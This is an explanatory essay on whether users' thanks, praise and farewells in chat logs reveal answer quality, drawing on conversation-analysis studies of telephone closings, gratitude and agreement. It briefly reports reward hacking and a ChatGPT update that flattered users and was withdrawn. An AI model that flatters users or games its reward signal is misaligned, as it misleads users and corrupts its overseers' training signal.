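# Telling ritual politeness apart from real evaluation in conversational feedback

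## What is conversational feedback, and why would anyone learn from it?

Conversational feedback consists of users' reactions to an AI system's answers within the conversation itself, such as thanks, praise, corrections, complaints, or the same question reworded. Users mostly write these reactions for their own purposes, but developers have begun to collect them from chat logs, treat them as evidence of how good the answers were, and train new models on them. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, call such reactions naturally occurring feedback because nobody asked the users for them.

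In an invented chat, a user asks a chat model to adapt a cake recipe from a round 20-centimetre tin to a 25-centimetre one. The model multiplies every quantity by 1.25. The user objects that the quantities should scale with the tin's area, not its width. The model multiplies by 1.56 instead and adds a new baking time. The user types "great, thanks, bye" and closes the window.

A developer can learn a good deal from the objection because the user says what was wrong and why, and anyone who knows school geometry can check it. The user would also have had no reason to write it if the first answer had been right. The farewell is harder to interpret. The user may have checked the new quantities and found them good, only skimmed them, or given up and decided to work the problem out on paper. People type "thanks" and "bye" in all of these cases. Nobody has baked the cake yet, so the quantities are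 also untested. A program that searches the log for signs of approval will still find two in the farewell's three words.

### How a chat model learns from approval

The misreading matters because such labels are then used to train models. The standard way of training on human approval is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Lambert's (2025) textbook of the same name divides into three steps. Developers start with a language model that can follow instructions. They then collect people's judgments of its answers and use them to train a second model, the reward model, which predicts how much people would approve of an answer and gives it a score. Finally, they train the first model, called the policy, to write answers that score well.

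The judgments are usually comparisons, in which a person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks one. The reward model gives answers A and B the scores r(A) and r(B). The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, uses only the difference between these scores to predict that a person will choose A with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, and a one-point lead for A gives about 73 per cent. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the choices people made. Where people mark single answers with a click, developers can train the reward model to predict the click.

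OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the last step for ChatGPT. The company gives the model a prompt, lets it write responses, rates them by its reward signals, and updates the model to make higher-rated responses more likely. No person needs to read these responses, because the reward model stands in for the people who supplied the labels. If those labels mix approval with politeness, the score will too. The model being trained may then raise its score without improving its answers, which researchers call reward hacking.

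Lambert points out that even when people label answers carefully, the one they choose is often only the better of those offered, and all of them may be wrong. He also describes this kind of training as only one part of how developers now train a model after its initial training on text. In mathematics, for instance, a program can often check the result, so no one's approval is necessary. Approval matters most where no such check exists, as in advice, explanations, letters and much of everyday conversation.

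### Why developers turn to users' own words

Good labels are expensive. Lambert puts the price of a smaller contract for preference data at about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over perhaps six weeks, and expects the buyer to discard a good part of the early batches. The data for the most popular models comes from professional workers who follow written guidelines and work on prompts that are not their own. Several research teams see this as a deeper problem than the cost. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, written at Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that trained annotators may not share the priorities of everyday users. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, also from Meta, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) add that annotators judge static examples outside any real task, and that the supply of their judgments grows with the labelling budget, whereas the supply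 of users' reactions grows with use.

Most chat products ask users to rate each answer with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, but few users click them. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examines nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant inside Google. The 372 developers in the sample exchanged some 36,000 turns with the assistant and rated about 200, or 0.6 per cent. A language model used to classify the sentiment of the developers' messages labelled about 8 per cent of turns as positive or negative. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports only 65 clicks on "dislike" in 40,000 sessions with a Chinese assistant, but more than 15,000 cases in the same sessions in which users repeated or rephrased a request.

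Hong and colleagues' explanation is that a click does almost nothing for the user's current task. A correction is more useful to the user because it may bring a better answer. Asking for feedback more insistently doesn't solve the problem, because direct requests can disrupt the conversation, a reason Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) give for using logs in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*. Silent behaviour is plentiful but ambiguous. For example, a user who shares an answer with a friend may be recommending it or making fun of it.

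Researchers disagree about whether the content of users' feedback helps in training. Liu and colleagues found that using it improved a model on short questions designed by researchers, but not on longer, more complex ones, and they called the feedback a noisy learning signal. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue that the problem is how improvement is measured. They had models revise faulty answers from real conversations, with and without seeing the user's reaction. The larger of their two models fixed the problem in 89 per cent of cases with the reaction and 70 per cent without it, and the smaller in 53 per cent with it and 26 per cent without. Yet a language model that compared the two revisions side by side tended to prefer the one written without feedback.

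Those percentages need some caution because another language model judged whether each problem was fixed, and on the real conversations its judgments agreed only weakly with a human check (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement). Don-Yehiya and colleagues had also removed all positive feedback before they began, since they were interested in repairs, so their result supports learning from corrections but doesn't test learning from thanks and praise.

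Some developers now do without the reward model. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) show a model the user's next message, such as a report that the generated code crashed. They then compute how likely each word of the original answer would have been if the model had seen that message in advance. Training discourages words that become less likely and reinforces those that become more likely. This method needs no labels, but it still assumes that the next message is related to the quality of the last answer.

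### What one turn reveals about the turn before it

Sociologists were working on that assumption decades before chat logs existed. Conversation analysis, the study of recorded talk, developed in the 1960s around Harvey Sacks, Emanuel Schegloff and Gail Jefferson. In *Conversation Analysis*, Goodwin and Heritage (1990) define the field's subject as the rules, procedures and conventions that make orderly and intelligible interaction possible. Heritage counts fewer than twenty papers up to Sacks's death in 1975. By 2020, yearly output had grown roughly fortyfold, and the method had spread from English to a broad range of languages.

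Its practitioners work from audio and video recordings of real occasions. They avoid invented sentences, role play and experiments because these narrow what people do, and notes taken on the spot because these lose detail. They transcribe the recordings, marking drawn-out sounds, false starts and the length of pauses to a tenth of a second. Like these transcripts, a chat log preserves the words in order and can be reread, but it has no tone of voice and only one of the parties is a person.

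Much of talk comes in pairs. A greeting calls for a greeting, a question for an answer, a complaint for an apology or something that serves as one. Conversation analysts call these adjacency pairs. The first half creates an expectation of the second, beyond the fact that the two often occur together. When someone fails to return a greeting, the person who greeted them notices, may try again, and may draw unflattering conclusions. Conversation analysts describe the missing half as "noticeably absent".

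A reply has to fit the turn before it, so it also shows how the person replying understood that turn. They may show that they heard a question by answering it, or a complaint by apologising. Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson (1974), in *Simplest Systematics for Turn Taking*, built a method on this, known as the next-turn proof procedure. The first speaker can use the reply to notice and correct a misunderstanding, and an analyst with the transcript can use it to see how the turn was understood without guessing at what was in anyone's mind. *Next-turn proof procedure*, an encyclopedia entry by van Burgsteden (2023), gives an example in which one speaker says it is a beautiful day, "isn't it?", and the other replies, "Yeh it's just gorgeous". The first remark offered an opinion and asked for confirmation. The reply confirms and gives an opinion back, so the second speaker evidently heard both.

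No better argument exists for reading user turns as feedback. The people in a conversation are constantly showing each other how the last turn came across, and they do it at the time, with their own purposes at stake. Don-Yehiya and colleagues start from much the same thought when they observe that people need no commentator to tell them whether a conversation partner is satisfied. In a chat log such a reaction follows every answer except the last. (The exception is a large one: in about a third of the conversations that Nam and colleagues studied, the user wrote a single message and never reacted at all.)

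But the principle is about understanding, and a user can fully understand an answer and still think it poor. A question and its answer also make a complete pair, so the user isn't expected to evaluate the answer, and no one will notice if they don't.

Sacks also distinguished between claiming to understand something and demonstrating it. Mondada (2011) retells his example in *Understanding as an embodied, situated and sequential achievement in interaction*. When someone mentions that they are staying in Pacific Palisades, a listener who replies "oh at the west side of town" demonstrates that they know the place, while one who replies "oh Pacific Palisades" only claims to. Similarly, the user with the cake tin demonstrated a close reading of the first answer by finding the wrong factor in it. By replying "great" to the second answer, the user only claimed to be content with it, and nothing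 in the log supports that claim.

People also don't usually speak in order to show how they understood the previous turn. Mondada quotes Schegloff's view that people mostly show understanding as a by-product of turns whose main purpose is to agree, answer, request and so on. Sometimes a speaker is trying not to show it. Van Burgsteden cites a witness under cross-examination who, when a lawyer suggested she had known a man was interested in her, replied that the man had asked how she had been. Schegloff warned analysts against treating the next turn as conclusive evidence of what the previous one meant.

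### Ritual, evaluation and praise with a purpose

Users of AI systems also say things for reasons other than judging the answer. A ritual turn is one that the user produces because the moment calls for it, such as thanks before leaving, largely regardless of how good the answer was. In an evaluative turn, what the user says, or whether they say it at all, depends on the quality of the answer. An analyst can tell them apart by asking whether the user would have typed the same thing after a worse answer. The objection about the area of the tin depended on the mistake, while the "bye" would have come anyway. It is hard to be sure about "great", and an analyst would want to know what else this user calls great.

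Instrumental praise is praise that a user gives to influence the system's next answer, as when someone writes "you're brilliant at this" and then makes a longer, more tedious request. It is neither ritual politeness nor an evaluation of the work so far.

A single message can combine ritual, evaluation and persuasion. Suppose the user had written, "Thanks, 1.56 is right! You're so good at this, can you do the icing as well?" The thanks are ritual, the remark about the number is an evaluation, and the compliment is meant to get help with the icing. A program that gives the whole message one score for positive feeling will count all three as praise for the answer. Nam and colleagues based their method on the observation that a prompt often both comments on the last answer and gives a new instruction. One of their most positive examples begins, "Thanks, that fixed the build error". The second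 half is the evidence, because a developer could write it only after trying the fix.

In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) divide messages into parts according to what the model should learn from each. Their example message corrects a fact, holds the model to a length limit, suggests a kitchen analogy and requests an unrelated poem. They let the correction and the length limit change the model's default behaviour, keep the analogy for cases where it suits, and discard the poem request. They have no category for politeness, but they discard any part of a message that names no specific property of the requested answer, which would include a bare "thanks".

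### Satisfaction, correctness and later usefulness

Even when a user is plainly evaluating an answer, it can be unclear what they are judging. They may mean that they were satisfied when they read it, that it was correct, or that it proved useful afterwards. These judgments can easily differ. Nam and colleagues warn that a user may be annoyed by a correct answer they do not understand, or pleased with a plausible one that is subtly wrong. OpenAI lists whether answers are correct, whether they are helpful and whether users like them as separate questions it wants its reward signals to capture.

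Suppose the second answer in the cake chat gave the right quantities but too short a baking time. The user was satisfied and ended the chat with "great, thanks, bye", but the answer was only partly correct, and the cake came out raw in the middle. Even a fully correct answer might have been useless if the guests didn't eat eggs.

Users' feedback depends on what they have done before giving it. Someone who replies within seconds can report an impression. Someone who has run the code or baked the cake can report a result, but may have left the conversation by then, and a complaint in a new chat the next day is hard to connect with the answer that caused it. Developers who train on immediate reactions therefore get far more first impressions than results. OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, when it withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users. In its statement at the time,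 *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

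## What do "thank you", "great" and "goodbye" do in a conversation?

The user with the cake tin left the chat with "great, thanks, bye". An analyst needs to know what else people use these words for before judging how much they reveal about the answer. Much of the evidence comes from recordings of telephone calls, where the parties can't see each other and have to arrange the ending in words.

### Why people cannot simply stop talking

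Schegloff and Sacks (1973), in *Opening up Closings*, start from how people take turns. Whenever one speaker finishes, someone else should begin, and because this rule applies after every turn, it keeps a conversation going but provides no way to end it. A speaker can't end the conversation by just going silent, because the other person will attribute the silence to that speaker and may take it for anger or brusqueness. Together, they have to reach a point where one finishes and neither expects more talk.

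People end a conversation with a pair of turns such as "bye" and "bye", which Schegloff and Sacks call a terminal exchange. One "bye" is not enough, because the person who says it is proposing to end the conversation now and needs to know whether the other person has understood and is willing. The second "bye" confirms both. Someone who says "goodbye" and hangs up before the other can answer seems angry or curt. People are therefore expected to return a farewell, much as they are expected to return a greeting, so even a caller who learned nothing will usually say "bye".

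Schegloff and Sacks list "ok", "see you", "thank you" and "you're welcome" among the other words that people use to end a conversation. They add that nobody can recognise an ending by these words alone, since all of them have other uses. An analyst has to look at where the word comes in the conversation. Likewise, no feature of grammar or meaning makes a sentence an answer, and people hear it as one because it follows a question. So a program can't tell what a speaker was doing with "thank you" by looking it up in a list of positive words.

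### The offer to end

A sudden "goodbye" would cause another problem, because the other person may still have something to say. People often wait to raise a matter until the conversation comes round to it, and sometimes it never does. Schegloff and Sacks recall a student newspaper's report on a meeting that engineering students at Columbia University had arranged with their dean to air complaints. Nobody complained. When a reporter asked why, one student said the conversation "never got around to that". Someone who read only a transcript of the meeting might have concluded that the students were content.

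Speakers usually deal with this difficulty by offering to end the conversation before they say goodbye. A typical offer, or pre-closing, is "okay", "so" or a drawn-out "well", spoken with falling pitch and with nothing else in the turn. This gives the other person a chance to raise anything they have left. If they only answer "okay", both have passed up the chance to continue, and they can say goodbye. The shortest proper closing has four turns: "okay", "okay", "bye bye", "bye".

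Schegloff and Sacks prefer the term "possible pre-closing", because the other party is free to carry on. In one of their transcripts, the first offer to end comes on page twenty of eighty-five. They also collected less obvious offers, such as "I gotta go" and "This is costing you a lot of money". The literal content of such remarks hardly matters. In one call, a man phoned to invite a woman out and learned that she was already going to dinner. He told her to get dressed and collect her free food, she replied "Okay then Jack", and they said goodbye. Her "okay" accepted the end of the call and was not a promise to get dressed. A chat user who types "okay" after a page of advice may likewise be accepting the end of the conversation, and may have no intention of following the advice.

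An offer to end a conversation can still tell us something about satisfaction. Schegloff and Sacks describe conversations that both parties expect to have a single topic, as when a student comes to a teacher's office with a question. The student may be satisfied if they offer to end as soon as the teacher has dealt with the question, and dissatisfied if the teacher tries to end and they don't go along. Many conversations with AI systems have this form, since the user arrives with one question and decides when to leave. A user who writes "okay, thanks" after the first answer has decided not to ask anything more, but may have done so because they have given up.

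### One call, turn by turn

Schegloff and Sacks transcribe part of a call between a woman and a man named Crandall, apparently a radio presenter. She asks what something would cost, and when he guesses about twenty-five dollars, she says "Oh boy" and laughs. She is reacting to the price without saying whether his guess is any good.

Then she says "Okay, thank you." She accepts the answer and finishes with the question by saying "okay", then offers to end the call by saying "thank you". Crandall replies "Okay dear", which shows that he has nothing to add either. They could now exchange goodbyes.

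Instead she says "Oh by the way" and tells him that she does like the new programming and has been listening. She has used the last chance to speak that a pre-closing provides. Schegloff and Sacks include the call as an example of "by the way", which they call a misplacement marker. A speaker uses it to signal that the next remark is out of place and that the listener shouldn't try to make sense of it from what came just before.

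Crandall answers "Good girl!" and asks her, as a favour, to write to a Mister Fairchild and tell him the same thing. She laughs. Because they have reopened the conversation, they need a second closing before they can say goodbye. He says "Okay?" and she says "Okay". This time Crandall says "Thank you", perhaps for the favour or the compliment, or perhaps only to finish. She says "bye bye" and he says "bye".

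A program searching this transcript for approval would find "thank you" twice, once from each party, but neither use evaluates the estimate of twenty-five dollars. The only clear evaluation in the call is the caller's praise for the station's programming. A program that credited every positive remark to the answer before it would count this praise in favour of the estimate. The phrase "by the way" can help prevent that mistake, in typed conversations as well as spoken ones, because it signals a change of topic.

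Unlike her earlier "thank you", her praise of the programming also wasn't needed to end the call properly. Schegloff and Sacks don't discuss whether she meant it, and a listener may well flatter a presenter.

### Thanks as a way of leaving

In service calls, "thank you" often serves as a pre-closing. Hansen (2016), in *Patterns of thanking in the closing section of UK service calls*, cites several linguists who had noticed this, particularly in British English. Dell Hymes remarked in 1971 that the British "thank you" seemed to be becoming a formal marker of the parts of an interaction, sometimes expressing little gratitude. Karin Aijmer called thanks "almost mandatory" at the end of business calls.

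Hansen studied 94 calls to a British housing association, a non-profit landlord for people in need. Most callers were tenants with a problem. The association gave its staff no instructions on thanking callers or ending calls, yet somebody said "thank you", "thanks" or "cheers" in the closing of 89 calls, or about 95 per cent. Four of the five calls without thanks were complaints.

One call shows how strongly the staff expected thanks. An employee promised that a colleague would ring back within twenty-four hours, and the caller said "all right love" and then "bye". The employee answered "no problem", which is a reply to thanks, not to a farewell. The caller quietly said "thanks" only after that. Hansen suggests that the employee was trying to get the thanks that hadn't come.

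Hansen found that people tended to exchange more thanks after a difficult call than after a smooth one. In 30 calls only one party, nearly always the caller, said thank you, and these calls had generally gone smoothly. In 45 calls both parties thanked each other, and in another 14 the thanks went back and forth over three turns or more. Most of the calls with mutual thanks had involved some trouble, such as a misunderstanding, a refusal or an open argument. In one call, a tenant had no hot water and the employee refused to treat this as an emergency. They disagreed over several turns, then thanked each other at the end.

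Hansen's explanation is that thanking overlaps with apologising. In both cases the speaker acknowledges having imposed on the other person and tries to put things right. Both parties also had reasons to smooth over a quarrel without mentioning it. The tenants depended on the association for their homes, and managers routinely recorded and monitored the staff's calls.

This explanation is less certain than the counts. Hansen sorted the calls by their pattern of thanks before she analysed what had happened in each, so she probably knew what she was trying to explain when she looked for trouble. A few of the unusual features she found were pleasant, such as an employee joking about her slow computer, and two calls fitted no explanation. Still, her results rule out counting thanks as a measure of satisfaction. She also cites a 1981 experiment by Herbert Clark and Wade French on calls to an American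 university's switchboard. Callers were more likely to say "thank you very much" instead of a plain "thank you" when the call had become more personal, and Clark and French counted a mistake by the operator as one of the things that made a call more personal.

When people say "thank you" also depends on what the other person has just done. Sikveland and Stokoe (2017), in *Enquiry calls to GP surgeries in the UK*, coded 447 calls from patients to three family doctors' practices. Patients were more likely to start the thanking when the receptionist volunteered a summary of what would happen next, and held back when none came. Sikveland and Stokoe conclude that "thank you" mainly serves to manage the end of the call, but that its timing, order and wording can also show whether the patient is satisfied.

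A summary helps a patient who needs to know when the appointment is, but it also makes the conversation sound finished. If chat users behave like these patients, an AI system could get more thanks by ending its answers with a summary, even if their content was no better. These studies didn't test this, but the possibility is a reason for caution when users thank a model more often after its style changes.

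### What satisfied callers add

If nearly everyone says thank you, how they say it may be more informative than whether they do. *Closing calls to a cancer helpline* (Woods, Drew and Leydon, 2015) examined this in 99 calls to the British charity Macmillan Cancer Support. All the callers had spoken to a specialist nurse. Woods and colleagues considered satisfaction surveys seriously flawed, so they looked for signs of satisfaction in the calls themselves.

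In 68 per cent of the calls, the caller began the closing by thanking the nurse. In the rest, the nurse began it, usually by offering to send a booklet or other information. Either way, callers almost always said at least a routine "thank you". Callers who seemed satisfied replaced the routine expression with a stronger one, often in steps over several turns, and often made it personal by mentioning the nurse's help or their own feelings.

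One caller asked whether she could safely visit her father, who had lung cancer, and the nurse said she could if she took the normal precautions against infection. The caller said "Lovely", then thanked the nurse "ever so much" for all her help and for "putting my mind at rest". The call ended a few words later. Another caller, a patient who had asked about her treatment and a holiday, thanked the nurse and added "I feel better now", with a rise in pitch. Woods and colleagues found that calls ended quickly after thanks of this kind.

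No caller openly complained about the helpline, but a minority showed their disappointment by leaving things out. One woman who had had breast cancer worried that a pain in her leg meant it had returned. The nurse told her to see her doctor. The woman said "Okay then" and thanked the nurse for talking to her, while the nurse was apologising for being unable to help in any other way. Woods and colleagues point out that the woman thanked the nurse for talking, not for helping. She then tried to say goodbye, but the nurse reopened the conversation to reassure her and repeated the advice.

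The nurses' behaviour is the best evidence that these differences in wording matter to the speakers. When callers didn't offer stronger thanks, nurses tended to repeat their advice or add to it, as if they had noticed that something was missing. The evidence is weaker on whether the callers were satisfied, because nobody asked them afterwards. Woods and colleagues acknowledge that such displays of gratitude are not definitive proof of satisfaction. They also found it hard to separate disappointment with the nurse from disappointment with the outcome. The woman with the painful leg probably received the right advice, since a nurse couldn't examine her by telephone, but a score based on her thanks would have counted against that advice.

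Chat logs pose a further problem because part of the difference was in the voice. One caller said "Right thanks for your help" after the nurse had pressed her to acknowledge advice. In writing, this resembles the relieved daughter's thanks because it mentions the help. Woods and colleagues treat it as routine because the caller's voice was flat and she said it only after prompting. A chat log would show that she had been prompted, but not that her voice was flat.

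Strongly worded thanks don't always express gratitude either. For contrast, Woods and colleagues include a call to a bank in which a clerk told a customer that he couldn't do what she wanted. "Okay never mind then," she said, "thank you very much". The clerk said "Alright", and she replied "Not really" and then "bye bye". A program that recorded only her thanks would have counted her as grateful. The words "never mind", in the same turn as the thanks, are a better clue to how she felt.

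### Thanks in typed conversation

All of these findings come from speech. *Thank you for your participation* (2025) examines typed conversation in ten discussion forums on the Chinese platforms QQ and WeChat. A moderator announced the end of each discussion. Participants' thanks before the announcement served as possible pre-closings. Thanks within the announcement helped to end the discussion, and thanks after it completed the closing, as a second "bye" does on the telephone.

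Thanks therefore help to organise endings in writing too, at least in these forums. Participants often interrupted the closing with other messages, and appreciation helped them and the moderator deal with the interruptions and finish in an orderly way. A private chat with an AI system is different, because a single user can close the window at any time, while a moderator has to bring a whole group to a stop. The study examines where people place their thanks and what the thanks do there, so it doesn't measure how much anyone valued the discussion.

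### "Great", "lovely" and "brilliant"

People also use short positive words to close parts of a conversation. After a question and its answer, the person who asked may add "okay", "right" or "great". Conversation analysts call this third turn a sequence-closing third. It shows that the speaker has received the answer and doesn't intend to pursue the matter. It is optional, but it helps both people see that they can move on. The "great" in the cake chat is in this position, after a request and a new set of quantities.

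"Okay" sounds neutral in this position, but strongly positive words can do the same job. *Brilliant, next question* (Antaki, Houtkoop-Steenstra and Rapley, 2000) describes interviewers using such words, which conversation analysts call high-grade assessments, after receiving an answer. The paper connects them with the completion of a unit of the interview. In an invented example, an interviewer working through a questionnaire asks how often someone sees their friends. The person says "hardly ever", and the interviewer says "Right. Brilliant. Next question". "Brilliant" presumably refers to the progress of the questioning, since one more item now has an answer, rather than to how rarely the person sees their friends.

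In a later paper, *Lovely*, Antaki (2002) examined whether people do something similar when they end everyday telephone calls. Antaki argues that a speaker who returns to ending a call can claim "ownership" of the closing, or take charge of it, by beginning the turn with a word such as "lovely". Here too the word is positive because things are reaching a satisfactory end, and it need not refer to anything the other person has said.

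Despite these findings, "lovely" and "brilliant" may sometimes be real praise. One of Hansen's callers said "Brilliant, excellent, thank you very much" to an employee, and Hansen cites the call as an example of staff doing more than callers had expected. She admits that this explanation is speculative. The caller may have been praising exceptional service, closing the call energetically, or both.

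In chat logs, "brilliant" and "okay" may both mark only that one task is done and the next can begin, yet a scale of positive feeling will place "brilliant" far higher. The rest of the message often shows more clearly than the strength of the word whether the user is praising the answer. "Brilliant, now translate it into French" probably comes from a user who is moving on, while "Brilliant, I'd never have thought of the tin's area" shows what the user liked about the answer. This contrast is inferred from Antaki's studies of speech, which don't measure how often each kind occurs in messages to AI systems.

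### Where people seldom say thank you

Thanks are near-universal in service calls, but at home people mostly don't thank those who help them. For *Universals and cultural diversity in the expression of gratitude*, Floyd, Rossi and colleagues (2018) used unattended cameras to record everyday life in homes and communities, in eight languages on five continents. They left out institutions and formal occasions. They collected every request in samples of the recordings, from passing the salt to washing the dishes, and noted whether the other person complied and whether the requester expressed gratitude.

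Floyd and colleagues found 1,597 requests, of which 1,057 received an immediate and clear response. People complied with 928 of these and refused 129. When people complied, the person who had asked showed gratitude 51 times, or 5.5 per cent of the time. The figure is this low even though the researchers counted "sweet", "good job" and even a nod as gratitude. However, they counted only gratitude that came directly after the help, so they would have missed thanks given later in the day.

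The languages differed, though less than stereotypes about politeness might suggest. English speakers recorded in Britain showed gratitude in 18 of 124 cases, about one in seven, and Italian speakers did so at a similar rate. Speakers of Cha'palaa, a language of Ecuador, did so in none of 96 cases. Cha'palaa has no conventional way to say "thank you", and speakers who know the Spanish "gracias" cannot translate it. For speakers of Lao in Laos or Siwu in Ghana, thanking someone for everyday help is so rare that it may seem bizarre.

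Floyd and colleagues tested these differences using Siwu as the baseline. It had the lowest rate of any language with at least one expression of gratitude, and only English and Italian differed clearly from it. The numbers are too small to estimate the size of the gap, but the higher rate in English fits the researchers' view that English speakers place a special cultural value on thanking. English-speaking parents teach their children to say thank you, and publishers sell books to help them do it.

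People rarely say thanks at home, but that is not evidence that they are ungrateful. Floyd and colleagues suggest that family, friends and neighbours expect help from each other as part of their ordinary duties, and repay it by helping in turn. Floyd and colleagues distinguish the feeling of gratitude, which may be universal, from the practice of expressing it, which varies between cultures. They also suggest that people in Western societies may express gratitude mainly in institutions and to strangers.

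Hansen's calls fit that suggestion. In Britain, people showed gratitude after about 15 per cent of successful requests at home, while somebody said thank you at the end of about 95 per cent of calls to the housing association. Floyd and colleagues counted individual requests, most of them made during some other activity, whereas Hansen looked at endings, where thanks help people to leave. Part of the gap must therefore come from the position in the conversation and part from the relationship between the people. Even so, the gap is wide enough to affect how one should read a "thank you".

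Where almost everyone says "thank you", the listener learns little from hearing it and more from not hearing it, as Hansen's four complaints without thanks illustrate. When brothers clear a table together, silence means nothing in particular, but a spoken "thank you" suggests that one of them did more than his share. So if a developer finds that speakers of one language thank an AI system half as often as speakers of another, the answers they receive may be just as good. However, Floyd and colleagues recorded people helping each other face to face, so their rates can't be assumed to apply to typed messages to a machine.

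### When thanks are more than ritual

The best-studied sign of real appreciation is an expression that goes beyond what the moment requires. Woods and colleagues describe in detail how callers strengthen their thanks, add to them and make them personal. What counts as going beyond depends on the setting. "Thank you very much" is more than a family breakfast requires, but hardly more than a call to a landlord does. It also depends on what the person usually says. The helpline study couldn't take this into account because it treated each call separately, but it is sometimes possible with a chat log that contains many conversations with the same user. None of these studies examined whether capital letters or exclamation marks can replace the rise in pitch that helped to identify satisfied callers.

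Thanks are also more informative when they name what helped, though the evidence for this is partly indirect. The callers in Woods and colleagues' study mentioned the nurse's help or their own relief, but seldom a particular piece of information. Hansen put thanks with a reason, such as "for your help", in the same category as thanks with a "very much", so her counts don't show whether reasons matter. The main argument for specific thanks is still the logical one that some remarks, such as the developer's "that fixed the build error", are possible only after trying the answer. Even specific thanks may come too early to establish that an answer was right. When the daughter on the helpline thanked the nurse for putting her mind at rest, she had not yet visited her father.

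Another plausible sign of real evaluation is that the thanks come well before the end, when the speaker still has more to ask and doesn't need them to leave. Woods and colleagues mention that callers sometimes thanked nurses for specific advice in the middle of a call, saying, for example, "that will be most useful", but they analysed only the closings. Sikveland and Stokoe studied timing within the closing. The value of earlier thanks is therefore an inference. Its weakness is that a "thanks" in the middle of a conversation can be a sequence-closing third, with which the speaker finishes with one question before asking the next.

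Missing or delayed thanks are better supported as a signal than early thanks, at least on the telephone. Hansen, Woods and colleagues, and Sikveland and Stokoe all found cases in which callers held back thanks after unsatisfactory or incomplete service. But a caller has to say something to end the call, so the other party can notice when thanks are missing. A chat user can leave without a word, and many do after a single message. Their silence may mean that the answer failed, that it was all they needed, or only that they saw no reason to say goodbye to a program.

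## Why does agreement say less than disagreement?

Besides thanking an AI system, users answer its questions and go along with its suggestions or object to them. Conversation analysts have found that people express agreement and disagreement differently, which affects how much a listener can learn from each.

### Two replies to an invitation

*The Timing and Construction of Preference* (Kendrick and Torreira, 2015) begins with two replies from one telephone call. Rose asks Bea why she doesn't come and see her sometimes, and Bea says "I would like to" before Rose has finished. When Rose invites her over for coffee that morning, Bea declines without saying "no". She says "Well that's awfully sweet of you", says she doesn't think she can make it, hesitates, and explains that she is running an advertisement in the paper and has to stay near the phone.

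Acceptance is the preferred response to an invitation, and refusal is the dispreferred one. Harvey Sacks described this pattern for questions in a 1973 lecture, published after his death and available in Portuguese as Sacks (2011), *Sobre as preferências por concordância*. People build questions to get particular answers. Those answers, when they come, are overwhelmingly short and immediate, while other answers come with delays, prefaces, softening and explanations. Sacks also noticed that agreement tends to come right after the question, while disagreement comes later in the reply, as Bea's refusal does.

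Anita Pomerantz extended this to opinions in her 1984 paper on agreeing and disagreeing with assessments. In the earlier exchange about the beautiful day, the reply "it's just gorgeous" agrees strongly because it goes further than the first remark. A weaker reply such as "yes, it's nice" also agrees, but she found that weakened agreement often comes just before disagreement. Similarly, a user who answers "it's fine" after a model calls its own draft compelling may be about to ask for changes.

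The term "preference" describes the form of replies and what people can expect of each other, not what the speaker wants. Someone who dreads a dinner party may accept the invitation at once, while someone who longs to go but has to work will hesitate, apologise and explain. A quick "yes" shows that the speaker gave the expected reply, but it is weaker evidence that they were pleased to be invited.

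The delay before a disagreement also gives the other person time to prevent it. In one of Sacks's examples, a speaker asked whether some place had a good cook. After 1.7 seconds of silence, the same speaker asked, "Nothing special?", and the other said "No" and explained that everybody took turns. A "yes" would have agreed with the first question. The speaker apparently took the silence as a sign that no "yes" was coming and changed the question so that "no" would agree with it, which left no disagreement in the transcript.

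### What the stopwatch found

For decades, analysts supported the claim about delay mainly with single cases and small collections. Kendrick and Torreira measured delay in 195 replies to invitations, offers, requests, suggestions and proposals, drawn from 185 telephone calls. They counted a reply as an acceptance if any part of it accepted, and otherwise as a rejection, which gave 123 acceptances and 72 rejections.

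The most common gap before the first word was about 250 milliseconds for both acceptances and rejections. Only long gaps separated them clearly. A quarter of the rejections began more than about 700 milliseconds after the other speaker had finished, compared with 9 per cent of the acceptances. A listener can therefore infer very little from a short hesitation about whether a "no" is coming. Listeners seem to apply a similar threshold. In experiments by Roberts and Francis, which Kendrick and Torreira cite, listeners heard recordings of someone agreeing to a request after gaps of different lengths. They rated the speaker as less willing once the gap grew from 700 to 800 milliseconds.

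Delay turned out to depend more on how people worded a reply than on whether they accepted. Some accepted with reservations, as in "Yes as far as I know", and some refused flatly. Kendrick and Torreira therefore sorted the replies by form as well:

| | Plain form | Softened, qualified or indirect form |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts | 87 | 36 |
| Rejects | 18 | 54 |

The plain replies most often came after about 175 to 275 milliseconds, and the others after about 375. Form is still a useful clue to content, since 83 per cent of the plain replies were acceptances and 60 per cent of the others were rejections. But judging by form leads to many mistakes, because more than a quarter of acceptances took the form typical of a rejection.

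A flat refusal can also be friendly. Leslie offered Joy some frozen food in return for a favour. Joy began her reply before Leslie had quite finished, saying "for goodness sake", no, she didn't want anything. Her blunt refusal was gracious because a prompt acceptance might have suggested that she had done the favour for a reward.

The first sound of a reply also helped predict whether it was a rejection. Replies that began with "well" were rejections 78 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for all replies. The figure was 67 per cent for "um" or "uh", 60 per cent for an audible breath and 21 per cent when none of these came first. These percentages can't be carried over to chat logs, because all the replies were about whether someone would do something and none evaluated an answer.

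### How a question tilts its answer

The wording of a question can make one answer easier to give than another. "You're coming, aren't you?" favors "yes", and "You're not coming, are you?" favors "no". Using "any" in a question also favors "no", because English speakers usually say "I have some pain" but "I don't have any pain".

John Heritage, Jeffrey Robinson and colleagues tested whether this matters when people have something to say. For *Reducing patients' unmet concerns in primary care* (2007), they recruited 20 family doctors in Los Angeles County and a town in Pennsylvania, and 224 patients with acute complaints. Before the visit, each patient listed the concerns they wanted to raise. The researchers filmed the visits and counted a listed concern as unmet if nobody dealt with it.

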